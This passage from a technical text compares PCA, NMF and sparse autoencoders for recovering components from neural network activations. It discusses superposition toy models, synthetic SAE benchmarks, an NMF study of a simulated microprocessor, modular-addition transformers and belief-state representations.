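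Intervention tests also need a baseline. Makelov and colleagues repeated their editing test with an SAE whose directions were fixed at their random starting values, and it did significantly worse. Korznikov and colleagues found the same on RAVEL, a test of editing single facts in a language model, where fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 and fully trained ones about 0.72 to 0.74. But when they let the directions move slightly, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, the SAE scored about as well as a fully trained one. A good editing score therefore shows that the components give some control over the network, but directions that stay close to their random starting values can give similar control.

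## More components than dimensions

The worked examples so far have had at least as many neurons as components. A layer in superposition has fewer neurons than components, so PCA cannot find all of its components, however much data is available. NMF can return as many factors as the analyst chooses, but with one factor per neuron it can fit any data perfectly without finding any of the components. Sparse autoencoders are designed to avoid both problems by assuming that most components are absent from most samples.

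### Why training produces superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough to analyse by hand. Each network compresses m input variables into d numbers and then rebuilds them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each variable in x is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of variable i in the latent space. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on the variables the experimenters chose to make important.

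Without the ReLU, the network keeps the d most important variables on perpendicular directions and drops the rest, much as PCA would. To explain this, Elhage and colleagues adapt a result by Saxe and colleagues, which gives the linear network's loss as roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of variable i and the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. The first sum falls as the network represents more variables, and the second rises when their directions overlap. Take two variables of importance 1 and a single dimension. Keeping only the first variable, with W = (1, 0), costs 1. Giving the two variables opposite directions, with W = (1, −1), costs 2, all of it from overlap.

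The ReLU greatly reduces the error from giving two variables opposite directions in one dimension. If only the first variable is present, at strength x, then h = x and the two outputs are x and ReLU(−x) = 0, both correct. Errors arise only when both variables are present and partly cancel. If each is present independently with probability p, the expected squared error is p²/3. Keeping one variable and always guessing the average of the other gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.1 its error is about nine times smaller.

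The same thing happens with more variables. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used a network to compress five variables of varying importance into two dimensions. When the variables were always present, the network kept the two most important ones. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

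Larger spaces have more room for superposition, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, but they show that ordinary training can produce superposition when variables are rare.

### Correlated variables can merge inside the network

In another experiment, six variables came in three pairs and shared two dimensions. The two variables in a pair were always present together, but their strengths were independent. When each pair was present in at most 5% of samples, the network represented each variable in its own direction, with the two directions of a pair side by side. When pairs were more common, some of them merged, meaning that for a pair a and b, the network stored only the principal component (a + b)/√2 and discarded (a − b)/√2. One pair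 merged at frequencies of roughly 5 to 15%, two at 15 to 20%, and all three at 25 to 50%.

This complicates the idea of a true component. PCA's merged direction in the running example was a mistake, because the two neurons held enough information to separate d1 from d2. But a network that has merged a and b represents only their sum. If PCA finds that sum, it has described the network correctly, yet a researcher who scored it against the original six variables would count the result as a failure.

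Correlation can also make a network easier to analyse. When a network was trained to represent two sets of ten correlated variables in ten dimensions, it gave the variables within each set nearly perpendicular directions, and only directions from different sets overlapped. Elhage and colleagues suggest that researchers might therefore be able to use PCA on inputs that involve only one set. However, PCA also needs the variables to have different variances, and in this toy model every variable in a set has the same distribution of strengths. PCA would therefore recover the subspace that the set spans, but not the direction of each variable. The variances would probably differ on real inputs, so PCA might work better there.

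### PCA can recover at most d of m components

A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so PCA can return at most d components. If the layer contains m true components and each returned direction can match only one of them, then

recovery share ≤ d/m

Standard independent component analysis also returns at most one component per dimension. A scoring rule that lets several known components match the same recovered component can give a higher score, but then a single coefficient has to represent several variables.

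The limit is already low for the synthetic datasets that researchers use to test SAEs. It is 3.1% for Korznikov and colleagues' 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, and 4.7% for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 16,384 directions in 768.

PCA would usually fall well short of the limit, because overlapping components also add variance along each other's directions. In the version of Korznikov and colleagues' data with unequal frequencies, the most common component is present in about 6% of samples. By a rough calculation, it adds only about a third as much variance along its own direction as all the other components together add along an average direction. The total variance differs by more than that between directions by chance, so PCA would probably not find even this component. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, the most common component is present in up to 40% of samples and has about six times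 the variance of an average direction. PCA might well find it and a few others like it.

A similar limit applies to linear regression from the whole layer, even with labels. We can linearly transform the activations into d uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. If the true coefficients are uncorrelated and there is no noise, each coordinate's squared correlations with the m coefficients add up to 1. The R² values for the m coefficients therefore add up to d, so their average is d/m.

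Activations can still contain information about a component when its R² is low. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, a component typically has a strength of 4 or 5 when it is present, while the other components together contribute interference of about 1 along its direction. For a rare component, linear regression predicts the strength poorly because the interference is present in every sample, but a simple threshold detects most of the component's appearances. They trained logistic regression, which amounts to a weighted sum with a threshold, to detect each of the 4,096 most common components, and its average F1 score was 0.974. PCA has no threshold, so it can't filter out the interference this way.

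### Extra NMF factors need a penalty

NMF directions do not have to be perpendicular, so the analyst can ask for more factors than there are neurons. For example, a cone in three dimensions can have four edges, and NMF could in principle return all four.

Once k reaches d, plain NMF can reconstruct any non-negative X exactly by using the individual neurons as factors, as in the running example. If k is larger than d, the remaining factors can be any non-negative vectors, with coefficients of zero. NMF can therefore reach zero error with factors unrelated to the true components, so a good fit doesn't show that it has recovered them, and a larger dataset doesn't help.

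The usual remedy is to add a penalty on the coefficients:

‖X − AD‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of A), with A ≥ 0

The directions must also have a fixed length, because otherwise shrinking A and enlarging D by the same factor would lower the penalty without changing the fit. Two dictionaries that reconstruct the data equally well can have different penalties, and the penalty is lower for the dictionary that builds the samples with a smaller total of coefficients.

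### What sparsity can identify

Three components in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Let

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

These are the corners of an equilateral triangle, which according to Elhage and colleagues is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare variables. Suppose each sample contains exactly one of the three components, all three are equally common, and their strengths follow the same distribution.

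The variance is then the same in every direction, so PCA's eigenvalues are all equal and the covariance matrix is the same as that of a round Gaussian cloud. A scatter plot, though, shows that the samples lie along three rays from the origin.

Penalizing the sum of the coefficients recovers the rays. The three directions sum to zero, so the opposite directions −d1, −d2 and −d3 also reconstruct every sample exactly. But building d1 from them takes one unit of −d2 and one unit of −d3, for a total of 2 instead of 1. Rotating the three true directions by 10 degrees raises the total from 1 to 1.29. By the triangle inequality, building a unit vector from unit vectors requires coefficients that total at least 1, and the total is exactly 1 only when the vector itself is used. Only the three true directions therefore reach the minimum.

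The advantage depends on components appearing mostly on their own. If d1 and d2 always appeared together at equal strength, the penalty for using a single direction along d1 + d2 would be half that for using two separate directions, which would favour the merged component. If all three appeared together at equal strength, they would cancel, and the sample would look as if it contained no components.

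Given the right directions, the coefficients are unique if each activation in d dimensions combines at most d/2 components and the directions are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. If two different sets of s components produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2s directions that equals zero, which is impossible when 2s is no larger than d. Korznikov and colleagues' samples contain 20 components on average in 100 dimensions, well below the limit of 50. Compressed sensing builds on this idea. Finding the directions is harder than finding the coefficients, and Korznikov and colleagues note that it is computationally intractable in the worst case.

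### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE solves nearly the same problem as the penalised factorisation, except that it calculates the coefficients with a small network:

z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here z holds the coefficients of one sample, as a row of A does, and the columns of W_dec are the directions, the rows of D. The function f is a ReLU or something similar, so the coefficients are not negative. The original design minimises

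‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σzⱼ

Apart from the added bias, this is semi-NMF with a sparsity penalty and the restriction that the coefficients must be computed with one weighted sum and one nonlinear function. There are typically 16 to 64 times as many components as dimensions.

The penalty also makes the coefficients too small, since the SAE can lower the penalty by shrinking every coefficient slightly. Newer designs mostly control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients in each sample and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of samples, so some samples can use more components than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each component. A Matryoshka SAE also has to reconstruct the activations from just its first few components, then from a larger group, and so on, so common, general components tend to come first.

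Calculating the coefficients in one step is fast, but it can introduce errors even when the directions are perfect. Suppose the encoder in the triangle example takes the dot product of each sample with d1, d2 and d3 and then applies a ReLU. For a sample with d1 at strength 1 and d2 at strength 0.4, the dot products are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the SAE understates d1 and misses d2.

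### Tests with planted directions

A 2022 interim report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge on taking features out of superposition with SAEs described one of the early tests. Korznikov and colleagues took their recovery score from that report, but they point out that such tests typically used only about twice as many components as dimensions, which makes recovery easier. Their own data had 32 times as many components as dimensions.

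Korznikov and colleagues gave each SAE exactly 3,200 components and a target of 20 active ones per sample, matching the data. When all components were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while three other popular designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none. The data therefore contained enough information to identify nearly every component. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on active components leaves less room for alternative solutions.

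With unequal frequencies, the rarest components appeared about once in 300,000 samples. TopK recovered 43% of the directions in this setting, while the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%. Even these lower figures are more than twice the 3.1% that PCA could reach at best. But nobody in this study ran PCA, ICA or NMF on the data, so the comparison uses only the d/m limit.

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's more realistic benchmark, each sample has about 34 active components. Of the 16,384 components, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Within a tree, a component can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time. For example, a component for a dog breed would be active only when a "dog" component is, and never together with a component for another breed.

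Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on 200 million samples each. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the components best, even though their reconstruction was poor. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, well below the 0.974 of logistic regression. A likely reason for this gap is that logistic regression learns from labels. The SAE encoder's simple form probably doesn't explain it, because each logistic regression also uses one weighted sum and a threshold.

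Another design, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed the data best but recovered the true components poorly. It picks components one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit explained more variance but recovered the true components less well. More flexible ways of calculating the coefficients can evidently exploit accidental overlaps. They did not run PCA, ICA or NMF here either.

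The two studies disagree about which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark. With 20 active components, TopK had a mean maximum cosine of 0.64 and Matryoshka came last with 0.31. The studies used different training recipes and scoring rules. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also modified the Matryoshka training to keep more components in use, and they left plain TopK out of their comparison. One synthetic test is therefore not enough to settle the ranking of SAE designs.

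### Random directions as a control

Korznikov and colleagues applied the earlier controls with random parts to real language models. They froze either the directions or the encoder at random values, or kept each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The last column gives the accuracy of predicting a labelled concept from the most relevant component, where guessing would score 0.50.

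| SAE | Explained variance | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Training the directions clearly improves reconstruction but hardly changes how well the best single component predicts a concept. One reason is that the dictionary has 73,728 components, so some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

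Across 30 comparisons on two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls at concept prediction in 21 and at editing facts in 20. Korznikov and colleagues describe the controls as matching the trained SAEs, which is somewhat too strong given these results.

The control that keeps directions near their random starting values also leaves room for them to move toward true directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has essentially no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any random starting direction. But an SAE direction could be the sum of 0.8 times its random start and 0.6 times a true direction perpendicular to that start. Its cosine with the true direction would then be 0.6, while random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Frozen directions are a cleaner control because training can't change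 them.

A similar control is easy to run for PCA. In a d-dimensional layer, k random perpendicular directions explain k/d of the variance on average, so 77 random directions in a 768-dimensional layer would explain about 10%. An analyst can compare PCA's directions with random ones on explained variance and on any other task.

### A simulation in which PCA kept up

SAEs have not outperformed PCA and ICA on every synthetic dataset. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) simulated the activity of 20,000 genes in 100,000 cells. The simulation starts with 100 random variables that represent gene programs. It then adds a technical shift to them and switches each program on or off according to cell type. Each gene's activity is the sum of a random selection of the resulting values.

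An autoencoder compressed the genes into 150 numbers, and Schuster applied PCA, ICA, singular value decomposition (SVD) and SAEs to these. The table gives the highest correlations between returned components and the simulation's variables at each stage:

| Variables | PCA | ICA | SVD | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| After the technical shift | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
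| After switching by cell type | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Schuster concluded that SAEs were not significantly better than the simpler methods at recovering these variables. There were thousands of SAE components to choose from, so the comparison, if anything, favored the SAEs.

Two differences from the other tests probably explain this. The 100 programs could fit in 150 dimensions without superposition, so the d/m limit did not hold PCA back. The original programs were also not sparse, because they follow Poisson distributions, most with averages so high that the values are almost never zero. Switching by cell type sets about 70% of the values to zero, and only at that stage did the SAE have the highest correlation, by a small margin. ICA did best on the original programs, which are independent, as ICA assumes. Some of the low scores are also partly due to the autoencoder, because its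 150 numbers carried less information about the earlier stages.

Schuster did not test NMF, although the simulation suits it unusually well. The gene activities are sums of programs with non-negative weights, 90% of those weights are zero, and the number of programs is known. NMF's answer may not be unique if one program never appears without another. With 40 cell types and each program switched on in 30% of them, about one of the 9,900 ordered pairs of programs should have this problem by chance. NMF might therefore recover most of the switched programs if applied directly to the simulated genes, and it would have been an informative baseline.

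### Does failure on synthetic data carry over?

All of the planted-direction tests assume, as SAEs do, that activations are sums of fixed directions. In real networks, some variables may lie along curves or surfaces instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and add that nobody knows how many components a benchmark should have, how strongly they should correlate or how much they should overlap.

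They reply that the benchmark sets a lower bound on the difficulty, because a method that fails when the linear picture holds exactly is unlikely to work when it holds only roughly. Korznikov and colleagues make the same argument about their own data, in which components are independent, and expect a more realistic test to be harder.

This is a good argument about linearity, but real activations could be easier in other respects. Both studies place the directions at random, or as far apart as possible, without regard to which components occur together. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, training gave correlated variables perpendicular directions when there was room, which reduces interference where it would do the most harm. Real components may also overlap less. In the benchmark, the cosine between a component and its closest neighbour is about 0.15 on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso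 estimate that a layer with 6,000 dimensions could hold ten trillion random directions with that average still below 0.1.

Part of the failure also comes from the benchmark's design, because the recommended SAEs have only a quarter as many components as the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice by arguing that SAEs for language models are also always too small, and that a good method should find clean components anyway.

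Success on synthetic data carries over to real models even less reliably. TopK SAEs recovered nearly every component in the simplest synthetic test, but on Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with some parts frozen at random values were competitive with fully trained ones.

The d/m limit on PCA holds for any layer with more components than dimensions, however its directions are arranged. It is uncertain whether a given layer has that many components, and how many of them matter for the behaviour a researcher wants to explain.

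## Tests on systems whose inner variables are known

Synthetic data are built as sums of components, but the internal state of a machine doing a real computation may not be such a sum. Microprocessors allow a test closer to interpreting a real network, as do some small transformers for which we can predict mathematically what they must represent.

### NMF on a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had reconstructed the chip's circuit, which has 3,510 active transistors, from microscope photographs of the silicon. A simulator based on this circuit gives the state of every transistor at every step, with no noise.

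They simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played the games, so the chip only booted them. They then used NMF to extract six factors from the first 100,000 timesteps of each run. In the notation used here, X has 100,000 rows and 3,510 columns, and k is 6.

They then took the Space Invaders factors and correlated each one's coefficients over time with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose they knew. The text of the paper names three strong matches:

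| Factor | Signal | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CLK0 | The processor's clock |
| 4 | CLK1OUT | The same clock in the opposite phase |
| 0 | RW | Switches between reading and writing memory |

Jonas and Kording do not report what share of the 25 signals the factors recovered. They name matches for 3 signals in the text, but this 12% is only a count of named matches. They plot the correlations of all six factors with all 25 signals, but the text includes no threshold for a match and no correlation values. They describe the pairs they show in detail as "particularly interpretable results", so these are the best cases.

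### Six factors cannot match 25 signals

With one-to-one matching, six factors can match at most 6 of the 25 signals, or 24%. Jonas and Kording chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, so the number is not an estimate of how many variables the chip has. The 6502 keeps its internal state in eight-bit registers, and tracking just one of them would take eight components if its bits varied independently.

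Combining the factors would not help much. If the 25 signals were uncorrelated, the R² values for predicting each signal from all six coefficients could add up to at most 6, an average of 0.24.

The three matches also contain less information than they seem to, because CLK1OUT is CLK0 inverted. PCA would need only one component for both. Suppose one transistor is on in the first half of every clock cycle and another in the second half, so the samples alternate between (1,0) and (0,1). After centring, they are (0.5,−0.5) and (−0.5,0.5), which lie along a single direction. NMF can't invert a factor, so it needs two factors for the same clock.

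One of the two clock phases is always active, so NMF can reconstruct a transistor that never switches off by giving it a weight of 1 in both clock factors. A map of the transistors in a clock factor may therefore include many that have nothing to do with the clock. The torso in the Swimmer drawings caused the same problem.

Unsurprisingly, NMF found the clock. With only six factors, NMF reduces the squared error mainly by describing patterns that involve many transistors, and the clock drives transistors all over the chip. A wire inside the arithmetic unit may determine the result of an addition, but ignoring it adds almost nothing to the error.

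Comparing the known signals with single columns of X, a much simpler method than NMF, would probably have matched more of them. Each known signal is the voltage on a particular wire, and a transistor controlled by that wire switches with it, so many of the 25 signals should appear almost unchanged in single columns. Because a chip's designers give each signal its own wire, the low number of matches is weak evidence about how NMF would perform on a neural network.

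### Why the matches explain so little

Jonas and Kording concluded that linking components to the clock and the read-write signal gives little insight into how the processor processes information. The chip could not work without these signals, but knowing that a component follows the clock does not explain how the chip decodes an instruction or adds two numbers.

Some correlations in the study were misleading. The switching rates of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A neuroscientist who found a neuron that behaved this way might conclude that it helps control brightness. Jonas and Kording knew from the circuit that none of the five transistors they plotted was directly related to brightness, and they suggest that the pattern came from differences between stages of the game.

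"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" gives three reasons why the factorisation revealed so little. One is that the recordings covered a narrow range of behaviour. The chip only booted a few games, so operations it did not perform could not appear in any factor. Running the same arithmetic operation repeatedly would be more informative, and is feasible on a simulated chip.

Another reason is that NMF is linear, whereas transistors depend on each other in nonlinear ways. For example, when a circuit adds two bits, the last digit of the result is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1 (exclusive or, XOR). If the inputs are independent and each is 1 half the time, this digit is uncorrelated with either of them. The three wires then have the same covariance matrix as three unrelated wires, so PCA cannot detect the relationship.

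NMF can fit the same three wires exactly in at least two ways, using either one factor per wire or one factor for each of the three states in which some wire is on. Neither fit shows that the third wire depends on the other two. The recordings suggest that such relationships are common in the chip. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were barely correlated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent predicted their joint activity very poorly.

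The last reason is hierarchy. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders are part of the arithmetic unit. NMF returns a flat list of six factors and does not show which are parts of others. Hierarchy can also make the factors non-unique, as it can for concepts in chess.

More varied recordings would solve only the first of these problems. The small number of factors is another limitation, and testing more would have been easy. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the project's goal as highlighting deficiencies in the understanding such methods provide. The study does this well, but it is not a benchmark of NMF because it reports no comparison with PCA, no results for other numbers of factors and no check of agreement across random starts.

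### How far the comparison with brains goes

Jonas and Kording discuss several objections to comparing a processor with a brain. Brains are analog and much slower than the chip, but they do far more in parallel. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Biological systems are noisy and redundant, while the chip is deterministic, and removing any one of 1,560 of its transistors stopped all three games from booting. A small team designed the chip over a few years, whereas brains evolved.

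They reply that many of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has fewer parts and only one type of transistor, and researchers can record or change anything in the simulation. They also point to similarities, such as specialised modules and rhythms in the brain that may act as clock signals. They conclude there is little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

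That conclusion is too strong for the factorisation, because a method that looks for patterns across many units could work better on a system that spreads its variables across many units. Artificial neural networks may well be like this, and they are as easy to record and manipulate as the simulated chip.

### Circles in modular addition

Small transformers trained on modular addition are closer to the networks researchers want to interpret. Power and colleagues (2022) reported that networks trained on such tasks can memorise their training examples and only much later learn to answer new ones, which they called grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a transformer trained on modular addition computes.

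The main network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and returns the remainder after division by 113. It has one layer with 512 neurons. After about 10,000 training passes through 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it answered nearly all the remaining pairs correctly.

The network uses a few frequencies k. For each one it does the following, with w = 2πk/113:

1. It places a and b on a circle by computing the sine and cosine of wa and wb.
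2. It combines them into the sine and cosine of w(a+b), using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 when c is correct.

Adding the results over several frequencies separates the right answer from the others. With only the frequency k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, nearly as much as the right one. The network in the study used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

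The team made this discovery without PCA. Early in the project, Lieberum noticed that quantities inside the network rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. The team then chose to look for waves in the vectors that the network assigns to the numbers, using a Fourier transform to measure how much of each wave they contain. The network's weights determined which frequencies the team found, and only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present in substantial amounts.

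### What PCA would show

PCA should work fairly well on these vectors. Over all 113 numbers, the sine and cosine of wa are uncorrelated with each other and with the waves of every other frequency, which meets one of PCA's conditions. If the directions are also perpendicular and the frequencies have different strengths, PCA separates the frequencies. If the sine and cosine of one frequency have equal variance, PCA can mix the two, but this only rotates the circle.

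This is probably why Kitouni and colleagues could describe a circle in the first two principal components of such networks. PCA can find that circle without any prior information about waves or frequencies. But if two frequencies are equally strong, four eigenvalues are equal, and each component may mix both frequencies. A plot of two components could then look tangled, even though the four together span exactly the right subspace.

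Even a clean circle takes some work to interpret. At frequency 14, consecutive numbers are about 45 degrees apart, and the closest neighbours on the circle are numbers that differ by 8, because 8 × 14 = 112, one less than 113. An analyst would have to notice this pattern to understand the order of the points.

One advantage of PCA over a Fourier transform is that it doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that not all operations in modular arithmetic have a known algorithm to look for. In multiplication modulo 7, for example, repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then returns to 1. If a network placed the numbers on a circle in this order, PCA would show the circle, while a Fourier transform over the usual order 1 to 6 would spread it over several frequencies.

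The waves in Nanda and colleagues' network are unlikely to be artifacts of smooth data, because the lowest frequencies would dominate such artifacts and the lowest of the network's five frequencies is 14. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also reports a small set of frequencies in recurrent networks. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports that networks that learn the task steadily, rather than by grokking, use Fourier waves in much the same way as grokked networks.

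### The network does not use everything that varies

Only five of the six strong frequencies appear to matter in later parts of the network, but PCA on the number vectors would return all six.

The problem gets worse in the layer of 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of them closely follow a quadratic function of the sines and cosines at a single frequency. Such a function can contain twelve waves, including waves in a alone, in b alone and in a−b. The output needs only two of these, the sine and cosine of w(a+b). An analyst using PCA could therefore spend most of their time naming components that the output does not need.

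The researchers found the useful directions by examining the weights that turn the neurons' activations into answers. Ten directions, two for each key frequency, account for nearly all of these weights. Projecting the activations onto these ten directions halved the network's loss, a measure of its error. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability. Keeping only the waves in a+b in the 433 neurons reduced the loss by 77%. Some of the variance that such a reconstruction leaves out had made the answers slightly worse.

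*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds a control using networks that perform addition modulo 31. It ranks the frequencies by their strength in the weights, measures accuracy after keeping or removing the strongest ones, and compares the results with those for randomly chosen frequencies. Both networks relied on a small set of leading frequencies, but one relied on more of them than the other. The number of components to recover can therefore differ between networks that perform the same task.

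### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used theory to predict a whole geometric shape. They trained small transformers to predict sequences from a hidden Markov process, which moves between states an observer can't see and emits a symbol at each step. To predict well, an observer must track the probability of each state. These probabilities form the observer's belief, which the observer updates with Bayes' rule after each symbol.

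One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit, and has three hidden states, one for each position in the pattern. An observer who starts in the middle and sees 01 knows that R comes next. An observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 1, but they have different beliefs about the hidden state. If both then see a 0, the first knows that the symbol after it is 0, and the second knows that it is 1.

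When a process has three hidden states, every belief about the current state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with a 64-dimensional latent space on this process, then used linear regression to predict the correct belief from each activation. The predictions closely reproduced the fractal.

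The researchers calculated the right belief for every input and used those beliefs as labels for a regression, so the method is a probe with labels from theory, not a discovery by PCA. To test whether the regression might force the data into the expected shape, they kept the same fractal but assigned its points to the wrong inputs. The regression then placed every activation near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. It emerged gradually over training, so the architecture and the random starting weights do not explain it.

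Could PCA or NMF have found the triangle without labels? If the activations depend linearly on the belief, each one can be written as

activation = b1·v1 + b2·v2 + b3·v3

where b1, b2 and b3 are the probabilities of the three states and v1, v2 and v3 are the activations at complete certainty. PCA would recover the plane of the triangle if beliefs accounted for most of the variance, and a distorted version of the fractal might be visible in a plot. But its axes would generally not point to the corners.

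Semi-NMF suits this problem better because probabilities cannot be negative. The minimum-volume version fits the smallest triangle around the data. In the 0, 1, R process, an observer eventually becomes certain of every state, so the data include all three corners and the smallest triangle is the right one. In a process where the observer is never certain, no activation reaches a corner, and the method may return a triangle that is too small.

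### Variables spread across layers

Shai and colleagues also studied a process that repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or. Its symbols, like the wires of the adder, have no pairwise correlation. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the process's hidden states. No single layer of the transformer represented these beliefs well, but regression recovered them from the activations of all layers joined into one long vector.

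A regression fits more easily with more dimensions, so they also compared distances between beliefs with distances between their representations in the network. The two agreed closely (R² = 0.95). Distances between next-symbol predictions gave an R² of only 0.31, so the network had kept information beyond what it needed for that prediction. It can drop this extra information before the last layer, where only the next symbol matters.

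The choice of layer can therefore determine the result of a factorisation. A researcher who ran PCA on any single layer here would miss much of the structure and might wrongly conclude that the network had never learned it.

Theory also does not guarantee a linear representation, so the researchers had to discover that the trained transformers had one. Shai and colleagues describe a transformer that Goldstein built by hand to solve the same exclusive-or task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. PCA and NMF could fail on such a network even though its builder knew the purpose of every weight.

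These processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect beliefs to need more dimensions than the network has, so the network would have to compress them. PCA could then recover at most part of them, for the same reason as in superposition. The researchers also did not test whether the transformers use the beliefs they represent to update their predictions.

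### Factorising sensitivity instead of activations

The chip, the modular addition network and the belief experiments all leave some uncertainty about which information in the activations the system uses. One way to reduce this uncertainty is to factorise a quantity that depends directly on the output. Matena and Raffel (2023) do this with NPEFF, a method related to NMF, in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*. NPEFF factorises Fisher information matrices, which describe how sensitive a model's predictions are to its parameters.

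For an input x, let g be the gradient of the log-probability of one possible output, with one entry per parameter. The Fisher matrix F(x) is the average of ggᵀ over the outputs, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. A small change δ to the parameters then shifts the predictions by about ½δᵀF(x)δ. NPEFF approximates the matrix for each example i as

F(xᵢ) ≈ A(i,1)·h1h1ᵀ + A(i,2)·h2h2ᵀ + … + A(i,k)·hkhkᵀ

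with non-negative coefficients. Each h is a direction in the space of parameters, and its entries can have either sign. For the 360-million-parameter language model in the main experiments, a full Fisher matrix would have about 10¹⁷ entries, so Matena and Raffel compress the gradients with random projections first.

They compared NPEFF with several other methods, including a singular value decomposition of activations, which amounts to PCA without centring. They looked for components whose 16 strongest examples all have the same correct label but not all the same prediction. Such a component may represent information that the model has but that other influences sometimes outweigh. The table gives the percentage of components that met this standard on three classification tasks:

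| Method | Film reviews | Question topics | User requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 15.0 | 1.9 | 20.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder on activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Singular value decomposition of activations | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These methods may have found real variables in the activations despite the low scores. Activations contain much information irrelevant to the task, so a component could track sentence length perfectly and still score zero.

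The evidence that NPEFF components affect the output is stronger. Changing the model's parameters along a component's direction altered predictions on that component's strongest examples 12 to 45 times as much as on random examples, depending on the task. For components from a singular value decomposition of gradients, the ratio was 2 to 6. Human judges also found a common theme in 78% of the components on one task and 90% on another, but in at most 3% of groups of random examples.

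A transformer compiled from a known program is a stricter test for a method like this, because the program specifies the steps behind every prediction. In their experiments on ordinary language models, Matena and Raffel showed that certain directions in the parameters matter for certain examples. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the model implements the algorithm those examples suggest.

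## Labelled concepts in image and chess networks

Nobody can list the variables inside a network that recognises photographs, so researchers use human labels instead. In images and board games, a label can include a location, such as the pixels that show a wheel or a square that is under attack. Researchers can draw an NMF factor as a map over the same picture or board and measure how well it matches the label.

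### One row for every location

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every location of a grid. Its output for one image is a block of numbers with height h, width w and c channels, one per filter. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, outputs a 14 by 14 grid with 512 channels.

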